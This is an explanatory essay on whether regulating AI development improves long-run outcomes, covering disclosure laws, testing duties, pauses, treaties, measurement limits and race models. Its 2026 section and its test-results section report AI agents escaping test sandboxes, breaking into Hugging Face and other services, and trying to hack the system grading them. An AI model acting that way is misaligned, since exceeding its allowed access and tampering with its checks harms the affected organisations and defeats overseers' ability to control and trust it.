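# Whether regulating AI development improves long-run outcomes, and whether regulation could itself lock in a bad future

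## The question, the kinds of rule, and where the debate stands

Regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) development consists of binding rules on how companies build or release AI systems. These rules range from duties to publish safety tests to outright bans. Voluntary promises do not count as regulation, since a company can drop them once they become costly. Supporters argue that oversight and restraint make advanced AI more likely to turn out well in the long run. Critics answer that nobody has demonstrated this, and some also worry that rules that lawmakers write too early, or never repeal, could themselves leave the world in a bad condition for a very long time.

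Can anyone show that regulating AI improves outcomes for decades, and could regulation itself produce a bad state that lasts? Answering one of these questions does not settle the other. For example, a licensing law might halve the risk of disaster but also give a government a power over information that it never gives up. A different law might do nothing for safety and expire harmlessly after five years.

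### Basic terms

The effect of a rule is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it, called the *counterfactual*. Someone who takes a cold remedy and feels well after a week cannot credit the remedy without knowing how long the cold would have lasted untreated. Similarly, a country that passes an AI law and then has no disaster cannot credit the law without knowing whether a disaster would have happened without it.

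A *catastrophe* here is a disaster that nobody can reverse, such as human extinction or the permanent loss of human control over AI. Societies have often learned what to regulate from accidents, but after a catastrophe there may be no one left to use the lesson.

The *hazard* is the chance that a catastrophe happens in a given month or year, given that it has not happened yet. Suppose a light bulb that is still working has a 1 percent chance of failing each month. Its chance of failing within a year is 1 − 0.99¹², or about 11 percent, and within ten years about 70 percent. Halving the hazard for only the first year lowers the ten-year figure to 68 percent, while halving it for all ten years lowers it to 45 percent. This is why people who fear an AI catastrophe tend to want lasting rules, which the other side fears.

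An *equilibrium* is a state that persists because no one able to change it gains by doing so. When the front rows at a concert stand up, everyone behind them stands too. They would all be more comfortable sitting, but anyone who sits down alone can't see. That equilibrium lasts only until the concert ends. *Lock-in* is a state that a society, once in it, is very unlikely to leave for a very long time. The QWERTY keyboard layout is a small example. It dates from the typewriters of the 1870s and is still used now that computers have replaced them. Lock-in can be harmless or even good, but the worry about AI rules is about harmful lock-in.

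### From disclosure to prohibition

Rules on AI development form a rough ladder, according to how much they allow a government to stop.

Disclosure duties are the weakest kind of rule. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes large developers publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which became law in December 2025 and takes effect in January 2027, gives them 72 hours to report incidents. Illinois enacted SB 315 in 2026. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) calls these three laws the strongest that any American state has enacted on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models of the day. Such laws let outsiders see what a developer is doing but not stop it, and the information they get can be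 incomplete. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by the blogger thezvi, points out that the AI company Anthropic wrote one safety document to comply with SB 53 and keeps another as its own working policy.

Mandatory testing comes next, and the European Union's AI Act is the main law that requires it. Since August 2025 the Act has required companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe to document them. The strictest duties generally apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a rough proxy for capability. Their developers must test them for serious risks, reduce those risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since August 2026. It can also ask a company to restrict or withdraw a model, so the Act partly covers the stricter kind of rule that follows. The nearest American counterpart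 is the FRONTIER Act, a bill that Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026. It would require independent audits of developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. The bill has not passed, and it will lapse if it is still pending when the current Congress ends in January.

A power to block releases goes further, because it lets officials act on a bad test result. In June 2026, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, proposed such a power for frontier models in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He modelled it on civil aviation, where the Federal Aviation Administration must certify an airliner before it carries passengers. Qualified third parties would test each large model for four dangers: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government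 could block or deter the deployment of a model with unacceptable results, but only on those four grounds and with protections against political favouritism. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Anthropic's accompanying framework would cover a developer only if it trains models with more than 10²⁵ operations and is also large, with annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion. Officials would review those thresholds at least once a year.

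At the time, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* described these ideas as far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington. By mid-September, about three months later, Senate negotiators had a draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models and would place a duty of care on AI companies (Stan 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, citing Reuters).

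Pacing means using rules to slow the most advanced AI development without stopping it. Amodei's later proposals are the clearest example. One would require a company that had built a much stronger model to wait, possibly for two to three months, before using it to develop the next one (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). The wait is aimed at recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop more capable AI systems. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait itself and has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, but these steps are voluntary, so they do not count as regulation.

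A national pause would temporarily halt the development of more capable AI in one country. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed one in September 2026, together with a permanent ban on superintelligence. Their bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, applies the ban to systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", and to systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The first part of that definition is wide enough that, read literally, it might already cover some existing models, although Casar has said that no one is coming for people's ChatGPT. Officials would have a good deal of room to decide whom the law applies to and what its terms mean.

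The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has written safety rules, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. After that, developers would need federal approval for each advanced model. Individuals who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison. The pause has no end date, so it would continue if a later government never finished setting up the department.

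The strictest kind of rule is an international prohibition. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. A pact between the United States and China that nobody enforced elsewhere would gain perhaps a couple of years. Their draft treaty, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, therefore has the two countries lead a coalition that enforces it worldwide. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a level that several models of 2025 already exceeded, and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². Inspectors would track AI chips, and no one could keep more than the equivalent of 16 high-end chips, worth about half a million dollars, outside a monitored facility. The treaty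 would also restrict research into better training methods, since these let a developer do more with the same chips.

Scher and colleagues think such a halt could last for decades. They concede that it would create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse, though they think the present course creates greater ones. They also concede that the political will for a halt does not exist.

The rules are ordered by how much each can prevent. This order is a poorer guide to how long a rule will last, because a disclosure duty can remain in force for a century and a pause can end in six months.

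### How the debate changed in 2026

At the start of 2026, the American federal government was mainly trying to prevent AI rules. In December 2025, President Donald Trump had ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. In February, the White House wrote to the leader of the Utah Senate, calling a Republican's transparency bill "unfixable". The bill, which resembled the California law, had cleared a House committee without dissent but then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). A June executive order set up a voluntary process for developers to share frontier models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

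Then, in late July, OpenAI disclosed that models under test had escaped an isolated environment, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI later acknowledged that they had also broken into four other services. Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its own models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems, and Meta admitted to one, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*. No one was hurt and the damage was small. The incidents are good evidence that developers can lose control of systems they are still testing, but it is much harder to tell from them how far any given rule would have reduced the risk.

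Even so, they changed who was asking for rules. On 3 September Bores and colleagues called on the leading companies to negotiate a common pacing framework that outsiders could verify, arguing that AI was likely to move faster than government. Six days later OpenAI asked for binding national regulation. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) wrote that the company wanted requirements to depend on what a model can do and to apply only to the handful of laboratories at the frontier. OpenAI also endorsed four California bills, including some it had earlier declined to support.

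The same month, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies must improve their models more slowly. His first reason was that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors. His second was that the Hugging Face agents had behaved like a fanatical collective, attacking targets nobody had set them and trying to hack the system that graded their work. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm might be able to take over the entire internet using a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. This is one executive's forecast, and he gave no calculation to support it.

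Amodei's plan had three steps: placing independent evaluators inside each company, setting common limits among companies in democratic countries, and then trying to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments. Sam Altman of OpenAI backed the essay and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk of xAI also endorsed it, though he expected companies to hold back releases while research continued at the same speed, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. That outcome would differ considerably from what Amodei had asked for.

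Governments were less receptive. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Trump rejected a slowdown and that China's *Global Times* called the essay an attempt to curb the country's AI development. Trump also told the United Nations General Assembly that he wanted no part of international AI regulation. A day later, the heads of two leading AI companies asked the Security Council for global safety rules. On 29 September, Trump did sign a voluntary accord with the major companies on internal controls, outside auditors and oversight by their boards. Its text allows that "it may make sense to codify these steps" later, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

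Much of the industry's own resistance has concerned preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Nearly all of that is extra tax revenue that the group expects from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the estimate rests on the group's own assumptions. The FRONTIER Act at first barred states from adding their own duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reports. In November Trahan announced a rewrite that would keep stricter state laws in force, but she has not released the full text.

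Other critics think the proposals are too weak. On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, named five elements for a federal law, including the speed limit on self-improvement, and repeated that a pause was "both infeasible and undesirable". Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI replied that nothing in the plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project warned of regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves the firms it oversees instead of the public, letting companies continue dangerous work with official approval. Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI liked the essay but doubted Anthropic's sincerity, because the one federal bill its lobbyists had promoted was far weaker. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* collects all three responses. Whether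 Anthropic publicly supports or opposes a bill could settle Bullock's doubt. Westover and Sheffield's objection would stand even if Amodei were sincere, since they hold that neither scientists nor regulators can yet reliably tell how dangerous a model will be.

When Sanders and Casar unveiled their bill, it faced long odds in a Republican Congress, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). After the November elections, Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Overriding a presidential veto takes two thirds of each chamber, which is 290 and 67 votes when every member is present, so a strong AI law needs either Trump's signature or many Republican votes.

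Some Republicans have joined proposals to slow AI down, and in a September poll 64 percent of Americans thought it was developing too fast. But AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus in early December on what a final bill would contain. The leading ideas include federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation and mandatory incident reports, and some lawmakers want certain companies to keep a working "kill switch". Lawmakers have not yet agreed on whether federal limits should override state ones.

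## What would count as showing that a rule improves outcomes

Lawmakers choosing between audits, kill switches and speed limits want to know which of them work. Saying that a rule "works" can mean at least four different things, and some are much harder to show than others.

### Four standards of proof

A *measured causal effect* is an observed difference in outcomes between places or periods with a rule and comparable ones without it. For example, American states introduced seat-belt laws in different years, so researchers could compare road deaths, which are common, in states that had a law with those in states that did not have one yet. Measuring an effect this way requires an outcome that happens often enough to count and a believable comparison for what would have happened without the rule, but it doesn't require a theory of why the rule works.

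A *model result* is a conclusion that follows from stated assumptions about how people and companies behave. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) built a model because they considered it prohibitive to test each regulatory option in practice. Their model is a game in which one company builds a general-purpose AI model and decides how much to invest in its safety. A second company adapts the AI model, for use in hospitals, for example, and can add more safety before selling the product. The two companies share the revenue.

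Suppose, for illustration, that with no rule the developer would bring safety to 6 and the adapter would raise it to 8. Now a law requires the adapter alone to reach 7. The developer knows the adapter must reach 7 anyway, so it saves money by stopping at 4. The adapter then raises safety only to 7, which leaves the product less safe than it would have been without the law. Laufer and colleagues prove that weak rules can backfire this way across a broad class of such games. They also find that suitable minimums for both companies can raise safety and leave both better off, because each can then rely on the other to contribute.

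The proof is sound, but it applies to real companies only as far as they resemble the ones in the game. In the game, safety is a single number that companies buy to earn revenue, and catastrophes don't occur. The result is a good reason to check whether a law leaves out the original developer, but it doesn't show how often real laws backfire.

Models with different assumptions can also favour different rules. *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI* (Bryan and Teodoridis, 2024) reports that economic theory generally prefers liability after harm to bans beforehand, because regulators know so little about where a new technology will lead. But it also describes a model by Acemoglu and Lensman in which harms are irreversible and tend to strike many industries together. In that model, it can make sense to keep AI out of high-risk industries until it has a good record in safer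 ones. Much of the disagreement is about whether mistakes can be repaired. Liability deters a company by threatening to make it pay later, and that threat may fail if a catastrophe could leave no court to order the payment.

An *expected value* weighs each possible outcome by how likely someone believes it to be, so people can calculate it correctly and still disagree about a rule. Suppose someone believes that the chance of a catastrophe is 1 percent a year and that a rule would halve it for ten years. The chance of a catastrophe in that decade falls from 9.6 to 4.9 percent, so the rule is worth having if it does less than about 4.7 percent as much harm as a catastrophe would. Someone who puts the yearly chance at 0.01 percent would calculate a benefit more than ninety times smaller. A critic might accept the 1 percent figure but reject the rule because they think it has a 5 percent chance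 of locking in a state as bad as the catastrophe.

A legislator who declines to estimate the risk from AI still has to vote, and either vote makes sense only on some view of how large the risk is. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes the Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who hold that estimating the probability of disaster from human-level AI is not meaningful because no past data exist to calibrate it. That is a fair objection to precise figures, but legislators don't need a precise figure to vote.

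A *guarantee* has to hold for every value of the unknowns that nobody can rule out. An engineer who does not know the exact strength of a batch of steel designs the bridge for the weakest steel the supplier might have sent. Similarly, a guarantee about an AI rule would have to hold however large the hazard is, however little safety research achieves and however rivals respond. Unless someone can rule out that companies behave as they do in the backfiring game, nobody can guarantee that a weak rule lowers risk at all. Narrower guarantees, such as one about the length of a delay, are sometimes possible in models of pacing.

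Anyone who states their assumptions can produce a model result or an expected value for a rule's effect on the risk of an AI catastrophe, and a few narrow guarantees may be possible. But the effect can't be measured, mostly for arithmetic reasons.

### Why nobody can measure the effect on catastrophe

Suppose a country passes an AI law and ten years go by without a catastrophe. If the chance of a catastrophe is *h* each year, the chance of ten years without one is (1 − *h*)¹⁰. This falls below 5 percent only when *h* is above about 0.26, so at the usual 95 percent confidence level, the decade rules out only annual risks above about 26 percent. Even with an annual risk as high as 20 percent, the chance of ten years without a catastrophe is about one in nine. Ruling out annual risks above 1 percent would take about 300 years without a catastrophe.

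Engineers made this mistake with the space shuttle Challenger, which flew successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986. Casper and colleagues cite those successes as one reason engineers neglected safety warnings before the tenth launch. By the same arithmetic, nine safe flights rule out only failure rates above about 28 percent per flight.

Showing that a rule made a difference is harder still, because it means comparing two hazards. Suppose the hazard is 1 percent a year without the rule and 0.5 percent with it. Researchers usually design a study so that it has a 5 percent chance of finding a difference that does not exist and an 80 percent chance of finding one that does. A standard approximation for the number of observations in each group is then

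*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.01 × 0.99 + 0.005 × 0.995] ÷ (0.01 − 0.005)²,

which comes to roughly 4,700. The unit here is one world observed for one year. Researchers would need something like 470 worlds without the rule and another 470 with it, all observed for a decade. They would expect about 47 catastrophes in the first group and 23 in the second.

There is only one world, so researchers have no control group for measuring how a rule affects its long-run future. Countries can't serve as controls for one another, because an AI system that escaped human control in one country would be unlikely to stay there.

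A decade without a catastrophe is very weak evidence that the hazard is low. Someone who starts out thinking annual hazards of 1 percent and 0.5 percent are equally likely should be about 51 percent confident in the lower one after such a decade, and 62 percent confident after a century. If the catastrophe is extinction, the evidence may be even weaker, because anyone alive to look back will find that it hasn't happened, whatever the hazard was. The same numbers apply to a decade without rules, so getting through one safely is almost no evidence that rules were unnecessary.

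### Counting something else instead

Since catastrophes are too rare to count, researchers and regulators count other things that happen more often and seem to be connected with them.

Counting near misses is the most natural substitute for counting disasters. If a steady share of near misses turn into disasters, a rule that halves the near misses also halves the disasters. The break-ins by AI agents that companies disclosed in July 2026 were near misses. But nobody knows what share of such events would end in catastrophe, and that share may rise as models become more capable. A rule could also lower the count without reducing the hazard, if it stopped the common, clumsy failures but not the rare, skilful ones.

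The number of reported incidents depends on how many companies report as well as how many occur. Suppose a new law cuts the true number of incidents from 100 a year to 50, and also raises the share that companies report from 20 to 60 percent. The official count rises from 20 to 30, and the law looks like a failure. If companies read their reporting duties narrowly, a law that fails could just as easily look like a success. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out that the European duty depends on a single definition, that of a "serious incident", whose scope is legally uncertain.

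Companies also have reasons to avoid documenting problems. Casper and colleagues note that Microsoft never published a report on its 2023 chatbot Bing Chat, which had threatened some of its users. They also quote legal advice to firms that an engineer's email about a possible defect can be damaging in court. After the break-ins of 2026, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI called voluntary reports from AI companies insufficient and asked for mandatory ones. Mandatory reports would give researchers more to study, but counts of reported problems from before and after the change would not be comparable.

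Compliance is easy to measure but can be weak evidence that a rule improves outcomes. The largest developers have already promised publicly to assess risks and to release models in stages. A law that required the same things might achieve perfect compliance and change nothing, because the developers would have done them anyway. Scores for the text of a bill are even less direct evidence. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that rates how strongly an AI policy emphasises goals such as safety or national security, and states that the tool does not assess whether the policy is effective.

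Test results seem to be a more direct measure of danger, since a tester can look for dangerous abilities, but they mislead when the test tracks the wrong quality. Casper and colleagues cite a systematic study by Ren and others, which found that many benchmarks meant to measure harmlessness mostly reflected a model's general capability. A rule that required good scores on these tests would reward capability. The agents in the Hugging Face incident also tried to hack the system that graded their work, so a regulator who relies on test scores has to be sure that the model did not tamper with them.

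These substitutes still have some value. If near misses became less frequent and independent test results and outside audits improved after a rule, and no other change could explain this, most people would reasonably become more confident in the rule. How much more confident would depend on a judgement about how these measures relate to catastrophe, so the argument would again depend on estimates of expected value.

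### Effects over centuries

A rule that clearly did good for ten years might have a different effect over two hundred. Suppose a rule brings a benefit worth 1 unit in its first year. If the benefit shrinks by 5 percent a year, the total over all years is 20 units, and more than nine tenths of that arrives within fifty years. If the benefit never shrinks, the total over a thousand years is 1,000 units, and only a twentieth of that arrives in the first fifty. A study of the first few decades would therefore measure most of the total benefit if the benefit shrinks at that rate, but very little of it if the benefit lasts.

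Extinction is permanent and lock-in is lasting by definition, so a rule that changes the chance of either has long-run effects even if a later parliament soon repeals it. The philosopher Hilary Greaves argues in *Cluelessness* (2016) that it is wrong to assume all other effects die away. Her example is a person who stops to help an old woman across the road. The delay shifts other people's journeys by a few seconds, which is enough to change which children some of them conceive. Everything those children and their descendants do then follows from that stop, and an AI law affects far more journeys than one person stopping does.

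There is also no guarantee that such effects will cancel out. If 10,000 effects are each equally likely to add or subtract one unit, their total will on average be about 80 units away from zero, far more than a foreseeable benefit of one unit.

In 2000, the philosopher James Lenman used this kind of reasoning against consequentialism, the view that acts are right or wrong because of their consequences. He argued that if nearly all the consequences are unknowable, people have no clue which acts are right. Greaves accepts that nobody can know which of two acts will turn out better, but denies that this matters for a decision. Helping the woman might lead to the birth of a tyrant, but so might walking on, and there is no reason to think either more likely. The two possibilities cancel exactly in an expected value calculation, so only the foreseeable effects remain.

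This reply relies on the principle of indifference, under which we treat possibilities as equally likely when the evidence favours none of them. Lenman rejects the principle, and its general form leads to contradictions. Someone who knows nothing about the colour of a book could give "red" a probability of one half, because the book is either red or not red, or one tenth, because there are ten colours to choose from. *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* answers Lenman without a general principle, arguing that baseless speculation about distant effects is no reason to revise an estimate. *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference* (2004) concedes that no independent defence of the principle is available, but argues that practical reasoning of any kind would collapse without it.

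These replies seem good enough for the case of the old woman at the road. AI rules are a harder case, because people have specific reasons to expect particular long-run effects, and those reasons point in different directions. Greaves calls such cases complex. A pause might give safety researchers time they badly need, but it might also give the lead to a less careful developer, or create a ministry that persists after the danger has passed. We aren't justified in assuming that these possible effects cancel out exactly.

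DiGiovanni (2026) argues in *Cluelessness* that people are unaware of many possible consequences and can describe the others only roughly, so they should express an option's expected value as a range of numbers. If one option is better on some reasonable ways of filling in the details and worse on others, a person who cares impartially about all consequences has no justification for preferring either. DiGiovanni thinks every pair of options meets this condition.

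DiGiovanni rejects the objection that unknown good and bad effects should cancel out in expectation, arguing that discovering a new consequence ought to change what one expects of those still undiscovered, which breaks the symmetry. Others object that people's best guesses are probably a little better than chance. DiGiovanni replies that nobody has a record of successful guesses on this scale, and that people who try to improve the far future keep finding considerations that reverse their earlier conclusions.

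Critics of AI rules should be careful with this argument because, if it succeeds, it removes the very-long-run case against regulating, including the fear of lock-in, as well as the case for it. As DiGiovanni says, it also doesn't affect other grounds for action, such as honesty and compassion. A government can want to protect people now alive and their children without a view about the year 5000. Most of the practical debate could continue on that basis, since an AI catastrophe within twenty years would kill or disempower people who are already alive.

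### Who has to prove their case

When nobody can measure whether a rule improves outcomes, much depends on who has to supply the proof. The *precautionary principle* favours protection when the science is uncertain, and Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, quotes a weaker and a stronger version of it. The weaker one, from the Rio Declaration of 1992, says only that a lack of full certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The stronger one, from the Wingspread Declaration, written at a 1998 meeting of environmentalists, puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. A bill in Hawaii would apply the stronger version to AI, according to Reason's *AI Regulators Are More Likely To Run Amok Than Is AI*.

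Sunstein thinks that the strong version of the precautionary principle gives no guidance. Every option carries some risk, including doing nothing, so a principle that forbids unproven risks forbids everything. Blocking a model that could design medicines, for example, avoids one danger but leaves some patients untreated. In his view, the principle seems usable only because people notice the losses a new technology might bring and overlook the gains they would miss. Sachs, in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, replies that shifting the burden of proof makes firms investigate the dangers of their products before anyone gets hurt, without requiring zero risk or ignoring trade-offs.

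That is a sensible aim where a company knows far more about its product than the regulator does. But neither a developer nor a regulator can show by measurement whether a model adds more or less than 1 percent a year to the hazard of catastrophe. Since developers could not supply the required proof, the strong principle, taken literally, would amount to a ban.

Adam Thierer, an American advocate of light regulation, wants the opposite presumption. In *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), he argues that society should generally treat innovation as innocent until proven guilty, because people learn how to make technologies safe by using them and correcting the failures. He thinks critics who want restrictions should have to prove the risk and weigh it against the benefits that would be lost. But he considers the most extreme controls appropriate where harms are highly probable, tangible,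 immediate, irreversible, catastrophic *or* directly threatening to life. He puts autonomous weapons in this group and most other AI outside it.

Thierer's exception may be broader than it first appears. People can learn from a failure only if they survive it, and the "or" in his test suggests that an irreversible catastrophe could qualify without being highly probable. R Street Institute's *The high price of regulating AI* gives a shorter version of the test that requires "a concrete, near-term threat", which is harder to meet. So a good part of the disagreement between Thierer and supporters of strict rules is about whether frontier models fall under an exception he already accepts.

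Advocates of evidence-based policy try to avoid a fixed presumption. Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, wrote that "highly committal policy" should require the evidence for the risks to meet a high standard. They recommended studying *marginal risk*, the danger AI adds beyond that of existing tools such as search engines. They also wanted more transparency, better early warnings and a plan that matches policy responses to particular discoveries.

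Casper and colleagues replied that requiring evidence before regulating can keep that evidence from appearing, because companies hold most of it and have little reason to share it. They point to the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, which used calls for more research to delay rules. They also criticise the 2024 statement for leaving out the industry ties of five of its seventeen signatories. Those ties are a reason to read the statement carefully, but they do not make its argument wrong.

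In their reply, Casper and colleagues distinguish rules on what developers may do, which they call substantive, from rules on how they do it, which they call process rules. In food regulation, an ingredient ban is a substantive rule and a nutrition label requirement is a process rule. They accept that weak evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, since these rules produce evidence. They list fifteen process measures, including model registration, outside risk assessments, whistleblower protection and incident reports. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had nine fully in place and the United States had one, a government institute for AI safety.

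The two camps have since moved closer together. Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* reports that the 2024 group, slightly enlarged, proposed in *Science* in 2025 that policy should speed up the production of evidence. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) counts modelling, simulation and historical experience as evidence, alongside observed harms. Both camps now support disclosure duties, but they still disagree about bans and licences. Better disclosure will not produce the roughly 9,400 world-years, counting both groups, that a measurement would need.

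Some critics of regulation demand proof only from its supporters. Bolt (2026), in *AI Regulation Has a Fundamental Problem*, objects that governments are regulating AI on the basis of predictions, and recommends waiting for practical effects and having faith in free markets. But the belief that markets will keep frontier AI safe is also a prediction unsupported by measurements, as is the fear that AI rules will lock in a bad future. Supporters of regulation make a similar mistake. Casper and colleagues call the risk of some unnecessary paperwork "practically negligible" next to the dangers of AI. That is plausible for a registration form, but they offer no measurements, and the comparison leaves out any larger powers the registry might later acquire.

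Tomasik argues in *Precautionary Principle vs. Expected Values* that one-sided burdens of proof lead to extreme conclusions and that people should compare expected values on both sides, which he says still justifies a high degree of caution about new and transformative technologies. An unequal burden can be consistent with comparing expected values if one kind of mistake is much worse than the other. Criminal courts presume innocence because people think it worse to jail an innocent person than to free a guilty one. If it is ten times worse, a court should convict only when it is more than about 91 percent sure of guilt. Similarly, if failing to impose a necessary AI rule is 99 times as bad as imposing a needless one, a government should act once it thinks there is more than a 1 percent chance that the rule is necessary. If a needless rule were certain to leave the world in a permanent state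 as bad as the catastrophe that a necessary rule would prevent, the threshold would rise to 50 percent.

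## The argument for restraint, premise by premise

Since nobody can measure whether AI rules prevent catastrophes, the case for them rests on an argument about how developers behave. It usually has four premises:

1. AI developers do not bear the full cost of a disaster.
2. Competition punishes a developer that is careful alone.
3. Researchers and regulators can turn extra time and oversight into safety.
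4. The rule that a government enacts and enforces resembles the rule in the argument.

If all four premises hold, a binding rule on every developer should make a catastrophe less likely. Someone who is 80 percent sure of each premise, and treats them as independent, should be only about 41 percent sure of all four. That level of confidence may still justify a rule when the stakes are high enough.

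### Who pays for a disaster

When a factory pollutes a river, most of the harm falls on people downstream. Supporters of restraint think AI is similar because the developer keeps the profit while everyone shares the risk.

One objection is that unsafe products lose customers. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) accepts that fierce competition should make AI companies spend a lot on preventing many types of accident, partly because a safer product is often a better one. But it argues that they neglect rare, catastrophic failures, and cites reports that leading companies rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities. Those reports are anecdotal, but the reasoning is plausible, because a customer can notice that a chatbot gives bad advice but not that it has a one in a thousand chance of doing something terrible.

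*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains why the risk of extinction may not make a developer careful, even though extinction would also kill its own staff and shareholders. Suppose a company expects a rival to release a system with a 30 percent chance of killing everyone, and its own system would be just as dangerous. The company faces that 30 percent risk whether or not it goes first, so its choice depends only on the prize. Under some conditions, companies then rush to deploy even though they expect to end up worse off. The risk cancels out completely only if the rival is certain to go ahead, the systems are equally dangerous and two releases are no riskier than one.

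In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models a less extreme case with three companies. If one hurries and makes a disaster more likely, all three stand to lose, but that company counts only its own third of the loss. The model leaves out losses to the public, so the real gap between a company's own loss and the total loss is presumably larger.

*Strategic Preemption* suggests making companies liable for smaller accidents. A company can't know in advance whether a system with the wrong goals would cause a small accident or a final one. If the company alone must pay for small accidents, that cost does not cancel out of its decision to release a system, and fear of it should also deter releases that might have ended much worse. This partly answers the worry that liability is useless against a final accident because no court would survive to collect.

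### Whether a careful developer loses

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training or delay new models whenever its safety measures fell behind. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, explained that stopping would help no one if rivals carried on.

The formal version of this worry comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In its model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has some capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score wins, and its safety level is the probability that the AI causes no disaster. If there is no disaster, the winner gets 1 and the others get 1 − *e*, where *e* is the *enmity* between teams, meaning how much each minds losing to another. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall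 Clause* (2021) restates the model and specifies that every team gets 0 if there is a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just under *s* − Δ. Winning that way is worth about *s* − Δ to the follower, and losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the enmity between the teams. The follower therefore gives up only if *s* is at most Δ/*e*, which is the highest safety the leader can choose without being overtaken. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60 percent. If enmity rises to 1, that chance rises to 80 percent.

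*Racing to the Precipice* finds that more teams and more enmity between them can increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill for winning. The danger also grows as teams learn more about each other. A disclosure law that let companies see exactly how close their rivals were could therefore do harm in this model, even though disclosure is the mildest kind of rule.

Gan estimates that one careful company acting alone might achieve about a quarter of the reduction in risk that three could achieve together. In the model's main scenario, three companies each put half their computing power into making AI more capable, and the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent. If one of them cuts that research almost to nothing, its rivals cut theirs only to 35 percent of their computing power. The risk then falls to 57 percent, and the company that made the deeper cut probably loses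 the market. If all three cut the research almost to nothing, the risk falls to 6 percent.

Many people call this situation a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes this, arguing that racing is against a country's own interest because it sacrifices safety and makes rivals more likely to race. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a blog post by a philosophy teacher, lets readers enter their own estimates of the risk of doom and see how the game changes.

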